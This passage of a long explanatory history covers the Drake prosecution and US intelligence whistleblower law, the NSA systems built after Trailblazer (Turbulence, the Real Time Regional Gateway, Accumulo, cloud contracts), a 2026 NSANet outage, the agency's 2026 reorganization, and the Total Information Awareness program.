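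The defense had a better argument about the documents themselves. The NSA declassified the first, an e-mail titled "What a Success", a few months after the indictment. J. William Leonard, a former head of the federal office that oversees classification, filed a formal complaint saying the agency should never have classified it. The second, a two-page document about regular meetings, was marked unclassified and had been on the NSA's internal network, but prosecutors argued that Drake should have known it was secret.

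Prosecutors asked Bennett to exclude evidence that the government classifies too much. According to FAS's *Overclassification is "Irrelevant," Drake Prosecutors Say*, they argued that such evidence would only show that Drake disagreed with the rules and had broken them willfully. But whether the information was classified also mattered to the four false-statement charges, which concerned his denials that he had taken, copied, noted down or passed on classified material. If the material was not classified, or if he believed that it was not, prosecutors would have difficulty proving that he had knowingly lied.

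The obstruction charge depended less on how the NSA had classified the papers, because a person can obstruct an investigation by shredding even an unclassified letter to keep it from investigators. If the government had evidence that Drake destroyed papers for that reason, this could have been its strongest charge. His supporters said the government's own expert had found no destroyed evidence, but no jury heard the dispute.

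### Secrets in open court

The trial was due to begin in June 2011. A trial about secret documents is difficult for prosecutors because the defendant has a right to challenge the evidence and the public can normally hear it. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge decide in advance which secrets the trial needs. The government can then offer a summary or substitute wording in place of those secrets, and the judge must decide whether the defendant can still defend himself properly.

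Bennett decided several of these disputes in the government's favor. In April he refused to dismiss the retention charges and rejected the argument that the law was too vague, according to the Knight Institute's *District Ct. Op., United States v. Drake* (2011). On June 2 he ruled that the NSA could withhold some unclassified information under a 1959 law that protects facts about the agency. He found that this did not harm Drake's defense, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Unclassified documents remain secret in Drake case*. But he allowed Drake to put the newspaper articles in evidence.

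The government then had trouble with its own evidence. In a June 5 notice listed in FAS's *USA v. Thomas A. Drake*, prosecutors said they would remove all references to a certain technology. Bennett issued a sealed order on the proposed substitutions on June 7, and the two sides signed a plea agreement on June 9. According to the summary in the Knight Institute's *Gov't Mot. to Dismiss Indictment at time of Sentencing* (2011), prosecutors said they were dropping the charges partly because Bennett would have let evidence about an NSA signals intelligence program be heard in public.

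This may well be true, but it does not show that the government would have won a trial in secret. Two of the five documents were poor examples of dangerous secrets, and a jury might have believed Drake about the rest. But the government's withdrawal does not amount to an acquittal, since prosecutors may reasonably give up a sound case if proving it would reveal something more valuable than the conviction. Outsiders cannot judge which consideration mattered more, because the government did not want to reveal the evidence that might have won the case.

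### What Drake admitted

Drake pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor, exceeding the authorized use of a computer. In the plea agreement, he and Justice Department lawyers stated that from about February 2006 to March 2007 he had used the NSA's internal network to obtain official information and had given it to someone not allowed to have it (Department of Justice, 2011). He knew the network was for official use only. The agreed statement refers to "official" information throughout and does not claim that he gave anyone classified information.

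The plea established that Drake had broken the agency's rules to help Gorman. It left open whether he had willfully kept national defense documents, lied to the FBI or destroyed evidence, because the government dropped all ten original charges. Nor did it establish whether the government had prosecuted him in retaliation for his criticism.

Drake might have a good defense today even to the offense he admitted. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using information for an improper purpose if they were entitled to look it up. The facts Drake admitted concern the purpose of his searches, not access to files that were closed to him.

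In the plea agreement, Drake also gave up his right to use the Freedom of Information Act to request records about his investigation and prosecution. He had the strongest reason to find out why the FBI had singled him out, and such a request was the usual way to do it. Other people could still seek the records, as the Reporters Committee did when it applied to the court in 2017.

Bennett sentenced Drake on July 15, 2011, to a year of probation and 240 hours of community service. Welch also wanted a $50,000 fine to "send a message" to other government employees, and complained that Drake had received a $10,000 prize for whistleblowing. Bennett refused to impose the fine. He said the case had already ruined Drake financially and that the government had put him through "four years of hell", according to the transcript quoted in *Handling of Drake Leak Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said* (Aftergood,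 2011).

Bennett was angriest about the delay. The FBI had searched Drake's home almost two and a half years before the grand jury indicted him, and Welch told the judge he could not explain why it took so long. Bennett called the wait unconscionable and compared the search to those British officials had carried out in the American colonies. His remarks are strong evidence that the government handled the case badly, but he did not rule that it had prosecuted Drake because he helped the auditors.

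By then Drake had paid more than $82,000 to a private lawyer and taken out a second mortgage. He was five years short of a federal pension and unlikely to work for the government again. He had lost a teaching job within days of the indictment and was working in an Apple store. An NSA colleague considering a complaint would have noticed these losses more than the distinction between a felony and a misdemeanor.

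### The destroyed audit papers and John Crane

Drake's lawyers had asked for the Defense Department auditors' files to help show that the documents in his house were left over from the audit. The inspector general's office replied that it could not separate out the papers he had supplied, and that it had destroyed most of the audit's paper records under a standard policy before the government charged him. Prosecutors argued that this made no difference because the defense had about 1,000 e-mails and attachments from his NSA account. The e-mails were only a partial substitute, since they might not match what he had delivered on paper.

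The Government Accountability Project also alleged that the inspector general's office had given the names of Drake and the complainants to the Justice Department for its investigation of the Times leak. The law required the office to protect a source's identity unless disclosure was "unavoidable during the course of the investigation". Officials had some room to judge what was unavoidable, but the group said they had not asked for Drake's consent.

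John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Defense Department, later supported both complaints from inside the office. He said he had tried to protect Drake's identity, but senior officials had revealed it, and that the office had improperly destroyed the audit papers. Crane had left on bad terms, but he had helped run the whistleblower protection system and was well placed to know how it was supposed to work.

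The office did not accept the wider charge of retaliation. It had already rejected Drake's reprisal complaint in a seven-page report. In a press release carried by Common Dreams (2015), Drake called the report "shoddy" and accused the office of destroying evidence that would have helped him. He had had to file his complaint with the same office that he believed had exposed him.

A magistrate judge also received a complaint about the missing papers. According to Truthout's *Possible Pentagon Destruction of Evidence in NSA Leak Case Probed*, it was unclear what she could do, since the criminal case was over and nobody was accusing the prosecutors of wrongdoing. The inspector general's office declined to comment. The Intercept's *Government Watchdog Conducting New Investigation Into Pentagon Whistleblower Retaliation* (2016) reported that the GAO was looking into the matter. By then, the Office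 of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints, had challenged the explanation that the inspector general's office had followed a standard policy. The challenge gave Crane some official support, but it was not a finding that anyone had destroyed papers to harm Drake.

### The law in Drake's time

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence employees a way to take a classified complaint to Congress. An employee reports an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible and send it to the head of the agency. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may still go to the committees, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions on how to contact the committees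 securely.

A complaint that keeps to this timetable reaches Congress within three weeks. But the law defines an urgent concern as a serious or flagrant problem, such as a violation of law or a major failing in how an agency funds or runs a secret activity. It excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A charge that Trailblazer's managers were breaking contracting rules would probably qualify. It is less clear that an engineer could use the law to argue that ThinThread was the better design.

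Despite its title, the act did not forbid reprisals. Drake had to rely on the older Inspector General Act, which barred Defense Department managers from punishing employees who complained to the department's inspector general or served as witnesses. That law did not protect the retired complainants, because the NSA could no longer fire them and the ban on workplace reprisals did not cover FBI searches of their homes.

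### Changes since 2012

In October 2012, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which prohibited intelligence agencies from punishing employees for lawful disclosures, including by revoking their security clearances. NSA employees cannot work without a clearance, so a manager who revokes one can end a career without formally dismissing anybody. An employee who loses an internal appeal can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the head of the agency.

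Congress put much of this protection into law in 2014 and extended it to contractors in 2018. Protected disclosures include those to supervisors, inspectors general and the intelligence committees. But Congress left enforcement to the executive branch and did not give employees a general right to sue over a reprisal. It also did not protect anyone who gives classified information to a reporter, however serious the wrongdoing it reveals.

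A whistleblower's complaint can succeed. In October 2024, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024) upheld a complaint from the Navy Cyberwarfare Development Group at Fort Meade, where a Navy official had recommended revoking someone's access to classified information. Robert Storch, the department's inspector general, announced the result.

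Three months later, President Trump dismissed Storch and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that federal law required. A judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general. The same month, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Defense Department, announced changes to its complaint system, including dismissing complaints without credible evidence faster and tracking people who filed them repeatedly. Baseless complaints do harm managers, and a long inquiry can stall an innocent person's career. But in a secret program, a complainant may not have access to the evidence that would make a complaint look credible at the start.

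The route to Congress has also been slow in practice. According to press reports, an intelligence employee filed a complaint in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless. Congressional leaders did not see it until February 2026, after a long dispute over how to handle its classified contents. The delay was far longer than the three weeks envisaged in the 1998 law.

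An NSA employee who thinks a secret program is failing can therefore tell a supervisor, an inspector general or, through the proper procedure, the intelligence committees. The employee can send them classified evidence by secure means and can use government channels to challenge a reprisal. But the employee cannot take the documents home or show them to an uncleared engineer for a second opinion, and has no power to make any of these officials act. Speaking to a reporter is risky even if the employee reveals no secrets, because NSA employees sign agreements to submit material for review before they make it public.

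### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden was working for an NSA contractor when he gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents in 2013. He has said that without Thomas Drake there would have been no Edward Snowden. Snowden had seen what happened to Drake, who had spent years talking to managers, congressional investigators and auditors, and he decided to go to the press with documents that could prove his claims.

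Snowden had an obvious interest in saying that he had no better choice. That August, Obama argued that his own directive had given intelligence employees another way to raise concerns, but the directive did not clearly protect contractors. It was also less than a year old, and Snowden could not point to a case in which it had helped anyone. Welch had asked for a fine that would deter other employees from following Drake's example. If Snowden's account is accurate, the prosecution did deter him from doing so, but he responded by taking far more documents.

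## What the NSA built after Trailblazer

The documents Snowden took are also the best public evidence about Turbulence, the group of programs that replaced Trailblazer. The NSA began work on it in about 2005, while Trailblazer was still running. Its teams built small, inexpensive test pieces instead of one large system. This was close to the gradual approach Hayden recommended to the Senate in April 2005. If the idea behind a small piece is bad, the team can find out within months, and the agency loses only that piece.

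Congress was unimpressed with Turbulence at first. In February 2007, Siobhan Gorman reported in the Baltimore Sun that it consisted of nine core programs. Two former government officials told her that Congress considered it "over budget, not delivering and poorly led", with little or no strategy for combining the programs. Critics in Congress thought it was repeating Trailblazer's management problems.

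The complaint about strategy is nearly the opposite of what went wrong with Trailblazer, whose managers planned a common framework before they had many useful tools to connect to it. Building in small pieces helps an agency avoid one enormous mistake, but someone still has to decide how the pieces will exchange data. The officials were anonymous and were summarizing a judgment that Congress had reached in private about a program only two years old. Their criticism shows that changing the method had not quickly fixed the management, but not how Turbulence turned out.

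Two of the five documents that Thomas Drake was charged with keeping were about Turbulence. One was an e-mail titled "What a Success", which suggests that someone at the agency thought that part of the program was going well.

### What Turbulence delivered

Turmoil, one of the nine programs, is a network of sensors on cables and other links. The sensors examine passing traffic and pick out the packets that belong to a target. A related system, Turbine, controls spying software, called implants, that the NSA has planted on other people's computers. According to documents that The Intercept published in March 2014, the two systems could work together to break into a computer.

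The attack begins when a target requests a web page. A Turmoil sensor recognizes the request and alerts a second machine, which sends back a forged reply. If the forgery arrives before the real page, the target's browser accepts it and discards the real reply as a duplicate. The forged page then directs the browser to a server that installs an implant. For example, if the real page takes 90 milliseconds to arrive, a forgery that takes 40 milliseconds succeeds. But if the sensor first has to query a computer on another continent, which takes 150 milliseconds, the attack fails. The sensor and the attacking machine therefore have to make their decisions near the cable.

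Turbine dealt with a shortage of people. In August 2013, the Washington Post reported from the secret intelligence budget that the NSA had implants on 68,975 machines in 2011. The 1,870 people on the project made full use of only 8,448 of them, about 12 percent. At that rate, between four and five machines per person, the agency would have needed more than 15,000 people to exploit them all. Turbine was meant to control implants automatically and in groups, so that the network could eventually grow to millions. Hayden had complained that ThinThread needed too much human help, but when the NSA had the same problem ten years later with a system it liked, it paid to automate the work.

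In March 2014, the NSA said reports that it had infected millions of computers were inaccurate. The documents support the agency on the number, because millions of implants was a design goal and only tens of thousands were then in use.

Unlike Trailblazer, which never reached full development, Turbulence produced systems that ran on real networks. But the leaked documents include presentations and budget requests by people who wanted their programs to look useful. The documents describe what the systems did but give little idea of whether they were delivered on time or within budget, so the 2007 complaint about the budget may have been right even though the technology later worked.

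### Searching intercepts in Iraq

Keith Alexander, the director who ended Trailblazer, also backed the Real Time Regional Gateway, a system for the war in Iraq. It grew out of a plan he made in late 2005, according to a Washington Post article of July 2013. Before the Gateway, American forces sent much of what they intercepted in Iraq to the United States for processing, and soldiers could wait many hours for an answer. The Gateway stored a large amount of data in the region and let analysts near the fighting search it within minutes.

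The system combined Iraqi phone calls, text messages and e-mails from many collectors with other battlefield reports. An analyst could enter a phone number taken from a captured bomb maker, see which numbers had been in touch with it, and find out roughly where those phones were. The system could also alert the analyst when one of those phones came back into use.

Speed matters because people move. Suppose a suspect makes a call and then drives away at 30 kilometers an hour. After six minutes he is at most 3 kilometers away, somewhere in a circle of about 28 square kilometers. After six hours he could be 180 kilometers away, in a circle of more than 100,000 square kilometers, nearly a quarter of the area of Iraq. Soldiers can act on an answer that arrives in six minutes, but one that takes six hours is useful mostly for working out whom he knows.

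Alexander's method was to collect everything and search it afterwards. A former intelligence official told the Post that Alexander preferred collecting "the whole haystack" to looking for a single needle. ThinThread's developers had instead chosen to discard most traffic as it passed. Keeping everything was useful in Iraq because an analyst who learned a new number could look up its calls from the previous week. Collecting everything was also easier there than on the global internet, because Iraq had a few phone companies, American troops controlled the territory, and most of the callers were not Americans with rights under US law.

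The Post wrote that the Gateway helped to break up insurgent networks and reduce deaths from roadside bombs by late 2008. In his book *@War* (2014), the journalist Shane Harris writes that General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, credited the NSA's work with helping to remove nearly 4,000 insurgents from the battlefield. According to an agency document that The Intercept published in 2019, the system played a key role in 90 percent of the 2011 operations in Afghanistan that came from signals intelligence.

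The claimed 90 percent measures how often people used the system. If analysts did most of their searching in the Gateway, it would appear in the history of most operations based on intercepts, including those that would have succeeded without it. Petraeus was a customer rather than the builder, so his praise is more credible than the agency's own, but he also had an interest in the reputation of the campaign he had led.

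Violence in Iraq clearly fell, but the cause is harder to establish. About 900 American troops died there in 2007 and a little over 300 in 2008. In the same period, President Bush sent some 30,000 additional troops, Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, and the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr ordered his militia to stop fighting. Any of these could have saved more lives than the Gateway. If some units got the Gateway months before others, comparing bomb attacks in their areas would test its effect much better than the national total does, but the military has not published such a comparison.

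The Gateway shows that the NSA could put a system into service during a war and that soldiers wanted it. Its builders had things that Trailblazer's managers lacked, mainly a single purpose and nearby users who would complain at once if a search returned nothing.

### Accumulo: a database copied from Google

*Bigtable*, a 2006 paper by Google engineers, described the database in which the company stored much of its data. NSA engineers began building their own version, Accumulo, in 2008. In 2011 the agency released the source code through the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software.

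Bigtable keeps its entries in one enormous list sorted by key, like names in a phone book, and divides the list into sections called tablets. Each machine handles some of the tablets. When a tablet grows too large, the system splits it in two and can move one half to another machine. To find an entry, a program identifies the tablet that covers its key and contacts only the machine that handles that tablet. An organization that runs out of room can add ordinary computers instead of buying a bigger one.

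Hayden had said that companies were no better than the NSA at inventing something new, but in this case the design had already been invented. Google had shown that it worked on thousands of machines and had explained how, so the NSA's engineers could focus on what Google had left out.

The main thing they added was a security label on every cell, meaning every single value in the table. A label is a short logical expression made up of tokens, and each user holds a set of tokens called authorizations. The server checks the label against the user's tokens before it sends anything back. Here is an invented record about a ship:

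| Cell | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Delta Shipping | None |
| Satellite phone | 555-0177 | SECRET |
| Last position | 12 miles from port | SECRET and SHIPS |
| Source | Tap on cable B | SECRET and (SITE4 or AUDIT) |

Ana tracks ships and holds the tokens SECRET and SHIPS. Ben checks that analysts follow the rules and holds SECRET and AUDIT. Carl is new and holds only SHIPS.

| Cell | Ana | Ben | Carl |
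|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sees it | Sees it | Sees it |
| Satellite phone | Sees it | Sees it | Hidden |
| Last position | Sees it | Hidden | Hidden |
| Source | Hidden | Sees it | Hidden |

For the source, the server first evaluates the part in parentheses. Ben has AUDIT but not SITE4, and either is enough. He also has SECRET, so the whole expression is true and he gets the cell. Ana has SECRET but neither of the other two, so the expression is false. Her search returns three cells, and nothing indicates that a fourth exists. Carl works on ships but can't see where this one is, because the label on its position requires both tokens.

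Without such labels, an agency might keep a separate database for each group of users and copy data between them. Ten tokens allow 1,024 combinations of authorizations. Few would occur in practice, but even a few dozen copies are hard to keep consistent, and analysts can't easily search across them.

The labels are also harder to remove than ThinThread's privacy protections, which ran as separate components. Accumulo stores the label as part of the key that identifies a cell, so changing a label means writing a new cell and deleting the old one. But the protection still depends on the people in charge, as it did with ThinThread. Accumulo can't check whether somebody chose the right label, and an administrator can defeat all the labels by giving every user every token.

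### The Senate's objection and the effect of release

In 2012, the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote a version of the annual defense bill that would have barred the Defense Department from using the Accumulo database after September 30, 2013. The department's chief information officer could prevent the ban by certifying either that no commercially supported open-source database had comparable security, or that Accumulo had itself become a successful open-source project with enough industry support. The committee named HBase and Cassandra as alternatives that outside companies already supported, and it wanted the NSA's security features added to databases of that kind.

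The committee's worry was sensible, because an agency that writes its own database has to fix every bug and train every new engineer itself, and it may end up depending on a handful of people. The NSA's testers had found this problem with ThinThread. The NSA could reply that when its engineers started in 2008, no product on the market had labels on each cell, and that intelligence data was of little use to most analysts without those labels.

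The open-source release gave the agency a way to meet the second condition, and Apache had already promoted Accumulo to a full project in March 2012. That year, former NSA staff founded Sqrrl to sell products based on Accumulo, and Amazon bought the company in 2018. In 2014, the developers of HBase, a rival database, also added labels on individual cells, much as the committee had wanted. Users outside the government could then choose between the two.

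Outsiders could also test Accumulo. In 2014, Jeremy Kepner and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported adding more than 100 million entries a second to it on a large group of machines. NSA researchers had publicly reported their own trial in 2013, in which they stored and searched an artificial graph with about 4.4 trillion points and 70 trillion links. An engineer who doubts either result can download Accumulo and try to reproduce the result on a smaller scale. Nobody outside the government could do this with ThinThread, so the argument over whether it would scale has never ended.

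The NSA published the Accumulo database software but withheld the agency's data and most of the tools that analysts use to search it. The public can therefore judge whether the software works, but not whether it helps the NSA find more terrorists. Accumulo never became as popular as its rivals because relatively few companies needed such fine security labels.

### Renting computers from Amazon

The NSA also built a private cloud, a large pool of its own computers and storage that many programs share, and ran it for other intelligence agencies too. The CIA instead hired Amazon in 2013 to provide the same service, under a contract worth up to $600 million. By 2018, NSA officials were telling Nextgov that they were moving the agency's data into the NSA's own cloud.

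The agency then turned to industry as well, awarding Amazon a cloud contract in 2021 known as WildandStormy. The contract is worth up to $10 billion, though the NSA may spend much less. That maximum is far more than the estimated value of SAIC's demonstration contract, but the NSA was taking a smaller technical risk because Amazon already rented computing to millions of customers, while SAIC had to create something that didn't exist. The hard parts of the Amazon contract were security and moving the data.

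Microsoft, which had lost the contract, protested to the GAO on July 21, 2021. The GAO rarely audited intelligence programs, but it also decides companies' complaints about federal contracts, and it must do so within 100 days. On October 29, the last day allowed, it ruled that parts of the NSA's evaluation were unreasonable and recommended that the agency reassess the bids. The NSA did so and chose Amazon again in 2022.

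The people who complained about Trailblazer waited 27 months for a final report. Microsoft asked only whether the NSA had judged the bids fairly under its own rules, which is much quicker to answer than whether an agency is building the wrong system. But a losing bidder also has a legal right to a decision and lawyers with clearances to argue its case, while an engineer inside the agency who prefers another design has neither.

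### The network failure of November 2026

The NSA still maintains old systems. On Tuesday, November 17, 2026, employees lost reliable access to NSANet, the internal network on which they share classified information. The agency described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said that mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational, according to Associated Press' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). The agency gave no further details about the cause or scope. Reuters reported in *Classified US national security communications network hit by outage* that it could not independently determine how far the outage extended or how long it had lasted.

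Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to come back up as expected after patching. Researchers had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, with help from AI tools. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that on October 21, the NSA and two other agencies told organizations to install the patches immediately or take vulnerable systems offline.

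A patch can do this without being faulty. An old program may rely on a quirk of the software beneath it, perhaps without anyone remembering, and stop working when the patch removes the quirk. Engineers normally try a patch on a copy of the system first, but the copy may differ from the real network, and an urgent security flaw leaves less time for testing. Clayton's account and the agency's could both be true if the NSA installed the patches during planned maintenance. But the word "routine" understated the urgency of the repair, which the NSA had been urging everyone else to treat as an emergency.

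The trouble may have begun earlier, as one person told Matishak (*NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, 2026) that the network had been unstable for weeks. On the Tuesday, service was intermittent. The NSA staggered arrivals at Fort Meade and had closed the campus to most employees by the evening.

Reports differ about when service returned. On Wednesday, two sources told CBS News that the network was running again. But CNN's *NSA outage hits key facility for Middle East intel operations* (2026) reported that on Thursday a recorded message for employees described the situation as a "code orange" and extended the closure for most staff until further notice. It also reported that a senior official admitted patching was going "slower than expected". On Friday, November 20, a recorded message told employees that the agency was operating under "normal conditions,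 with exceptions", according to Matishak's *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026) also placed the apparent repair on Friday. The main disruption therefore lasted three working days, and most staff returned on the fourth.

The accounts of Wednesday probably conflict because people meant different things by "working." *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source who said that day that the network was up but that logging in put the heaviest load on it. If a system can handle ten logins a second and 30,000 people try to log in at once, checking them all takes 50 minutes, and anyone who gives up and tries again lengthens the queue. A network can therefore work for the few hundred people already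 using it and still collapse when everyone else tries to log in. *ABD basını NSA'nın gizli ağı NSANet'teki kesintinin giderildiğini öne sürdü*, a Turkish summary of CNN's later coverage, relays one source's claim that the agency called some employees in several times, but they went home without managing to log in.

The effects reached beyond Maryland to the NSA's center in Georgia, which handles operations in the Middle East. While the United States was at war with Iran, staff there could not use NSANet to communicate with colleagues deployed in the region. CNN reported that they switched to backup systems, and two sources told Matishak that the center's intelligence operations did not suffer. Both accounts may be right, though people usually work more slowly on backups. Some of the agency's other networks were unaffected because they were so old and isolated. As in January 2000, the NSA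 said that its essential work had continued, and outsiders could not check the claim.

Officials repeatedly said that nobody had attacked the network. Clayton told a House committee that he had a "very high level of confidence" in this. Airlines, a bank, Microsoft and the air traffic control system had all had failures within about a week. He said these had different causes and showed none of the usual signs of hacking. Several news organizations' sources agreed that the NSA had not been attacked.

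Large companies with no secrecy rules to slow them down also had outages in the same cluster of failures, so it is unfair to treat the NSA as uniquely bad at running computers. But a former senior NSA official told CNN that NSANet had gone down several times before during upgrades, sometimes intentionally, without making the news. The official said of the network, "It wasn't designed, it evolved," and thought replacing it would take too much work and money. An agency can get better at building new systems and still neglect the old ones, because a new database gets more attention than a month of testing patches.

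### The reorganization of 2026

Two months before the outage, the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told the workforce that he was reorganizing the agency. Rudd took over in March 2026 after a career mostly in special operations. His plan creates five "mission centers", for artificial intelligence, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the changes would begin in October. The new structure should be fully working in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

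The NSA's reasons for the reorganization come mostly from anonymous sources. Sources told Matishak (*Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, 2026) that the aim was to get intelligence to battlefields faster. According to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), officials said Rudd thought the new structure would better match the agency's priorities, and the agency did not respond to a request for comment. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 had also ordered intelligence agencies to buy AI faster and work more with companies, and the NSA was already using commercial AI models. A center with its own chief could make one person clearly responsible for that work.

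Matishak's sources said the centers would replace the existing directorates, but Infobae reported that it was unclear whether they would replace existing divisions or overlap with them. This matters because the AI center would get the engineers and budgets of any offices it replaced. If it overlaps with them instead, its chief may have to persuade five or six other managers before anything happens. The heads of the centers are to have the effective powers of a deputy director. Rudd said he might choose them from outside the agency, which worried some people connected with it. A former official said the NSA was begging people who had left to come back, especially leaders.

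The NSA's last large reorganization is a bad sign for this one. The agency began it in 2016 under the name NSA21, never completed it, and frustrated many of its own staff, according to RedState's *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (2026), a conservative site's summary of the Washington Post's reporting. A current and a former official told Matishak that Rudd and his deputy, Tim Kosiba, know the new changes will "break things" and plan to adjust as they go. That can be a reasonable way to change a slow bureaucracy if someone finds out quickly what has broken.

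Drake criticized the plan at the end of September in an interview on the radio program Between The Lines. He thought leaders facing a hard problem often reorganize because it keeps everyone busy and makes the leaders look as if they are in charge. He asked who would control the money, people and data, who would hold legal responsibility, and how the agency would keep its technical experts after handing so much work to contractors. "A label, by the way, is not a capability," he said. He called the timetable a warning sign because it allowed only a few months to transform a vast, technically complex agency.

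Drake left the NSA in 2008 and was relying on press reports, so he can't know the details of what Rudd's staff have planned. He also has good reason to distrust the agency's managers. But his doubts fit the agency's history. Trailblazer was also supposed to change the NSA's culture, an aim just as hard to measure. The Real Time Regional Gateway, like Rudd's plan, aimed to get intelligence to soldiers faster. It put searchable data near the people who needed it, and a commander could tell within a week whether it helped.

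Rudd could apply a similar test by measuring how long a typical report takes to reach a military unit today, then measuring it again next summer. The new AI center would need its own test, such as whether analysts find more with its tools than without them. The NSA may well have chosen such measures already. But it can withhold even unclassified facts about its organization, so outsiders can't expect to see the results.

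## Total Information Awareness and whether secrecy explains the failure

The Defense Department began Total Information Awareness (TIA) in 2002 to find terrorists in very large amounts of data. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology, ran the program openly, so outsiders could see much more of it than of Trailblazer. The NSA was among the agencies that tried TIA's tools, and an SAIC subsidiary had the contract for its central prototype. TIA is the closest thing to a public version of Trailblazer, although TIA was a research project and the NSA wanted Trailblazer to be a working system.

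### What DARPA was trying to build

The idea came from John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, and his friend Brian Sharkey, who had managed an earlier intelligence-software project for the Defense Department. According to Shane Harris's *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006), they took the idea to defense officials shortly after the September 11 attacks. DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002 and hired Poindexter to run TIA.

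The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) gives the fullest official description of Total Information Awareness. Translation software would let analysts search foreign speech and text quickly. Other software would search databases for links and patterns that suggested a planned attack, and a third set of tools would let analysts at different agencies share data and work together. DARPA planned to hand the prototype to other agencies rather than operate the system itself, and senior officials expected these to include the police.

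A ThinThread analyst started from a known suspect's number and worked outward. TIA's researchers also wanted to start from a pattern, such as buying a lot of fertilizer, renting a truck and booking a one-way flight, and find everyone who fit it. Such a search can find someone no agency suspects, but the computer has to go through the records of a great many innocent people.

DARPA knew that this would worry people and planned to spend $13.8 million over three fiscal years on privacy software. The software would limit who could see private data, record what each analyst did, and stop analysts from working out facts they weren't allowed to look up. The last of these is hard because an analyst can combine answers he is allowed to see. Suppose he may count people but not see their names. He asks how many guests at a hotel bought one-way tickets, and the answer is three. He asks again, leaving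 out the guest in room 12, and the answer is two. He now knows that the guest in room 12 bought a one-way ticket.

The auditors printed projected costs for 14 of the 16 programs that DARPA had considered as parts of TIA. These costs total about $480 million for fiscal years 2002 to 2005. The NSA blacked out Trailblazer's estimated cost in the audit of that program.

### How the public program ended

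The department announced TIA in June 2002, but opposition grew mainly after November, when its acquisition chief described the program to the press. Critics also thought Poindexter unfit to run such a sensitive program because he had played a central part in the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed money to rebels in Nicaragua.

In February 2003, Congress stopped TIA's funding until the Defense Department dealt with the privacy question, and demanded a report within 90 days. DARPA delivered the report on May 20 and changed "Total" in the program's name to "Terrorism". The department also set up two boards to oversee the work. In July it canceled FutureMAP, a plan to predict events with a kind of futures market, after criticism from Congress and the public. Poindexter resigned under pressure in August. On September 30, a new law ended funding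 for most of TIA and closed the office he had led.

Three senators had meanwhile asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to examine the program's safeguards. The auditors criticized DARPA for never doing a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of the personal data a system will use and the risks of using it. They did not conclude that DARPA had violated anyone's privacy. DARPA had tested TIA only on artificial records and lawfully collected intelligence, so its managers thought others were responsible for privacy in later use. The auditors warned that the department could end up with a system it could not legally use without expensive changes. They also noted that officials acted specifically on privacy only after Congress and the public began asking questions.

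That report came out on December 12, 2003, ten weeks after anger among voters and legislators had led to the law that ended most of TIA. Thomas Gimble signed the report, and a year later he signed the Trailblazer audit by the same office, the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General. Both final reports came too late to make much difference.

They also stopped it for a reason that had little to do with engineering. TIA was then less than two years old, and nobody knew whether it would work. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Senate Should Restore TIA Funding* argued that a ban on research might cut off the debate before anyone could assess the program properly. The objection is fair because public pressure can end a useful project as quickly as a bad one. TIA is good evidence that scrutiny can produce fast action, but it doesn't show that the public would have noticed Trailblazer's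 technical problems.

### What moved to the NSA

According to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), the ban did not cover certain "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, and Congress described those tools in a classified annex. An extract posted by beSpacific, a research blog, adds that agencies could use the tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. Congress let four research projects continue, three of which had been part of TIA.

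Harris reported in February 2006 that two of TIA's most important parts had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office at the NSA's headquarters. The first was the prototype that tied the other tools together. In late 2002, SAIC's subsidiary Hicks & Associates had won a $19 million contract to build it. When Congress withdrew the money, Sharkey, by then an executive at Hicks, told his subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the project would now be called Basketball. The second part, a set of tools called Genoa II that was meant to help teams of analysts anticipate attacks, was renamed Topsail.

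Much of this rests on anonymous sources, but National Journal also found a public Defense Department document that described Basketball in exactly the words of the original TIA contract. The document shows that Basketball had full funding until at least September 2004. SAIC received $3.7 million for Topsail in October 2005, but by the following February the Air Force laboratory that managed Topsail's contracts said the project was being canceled for lack of money.

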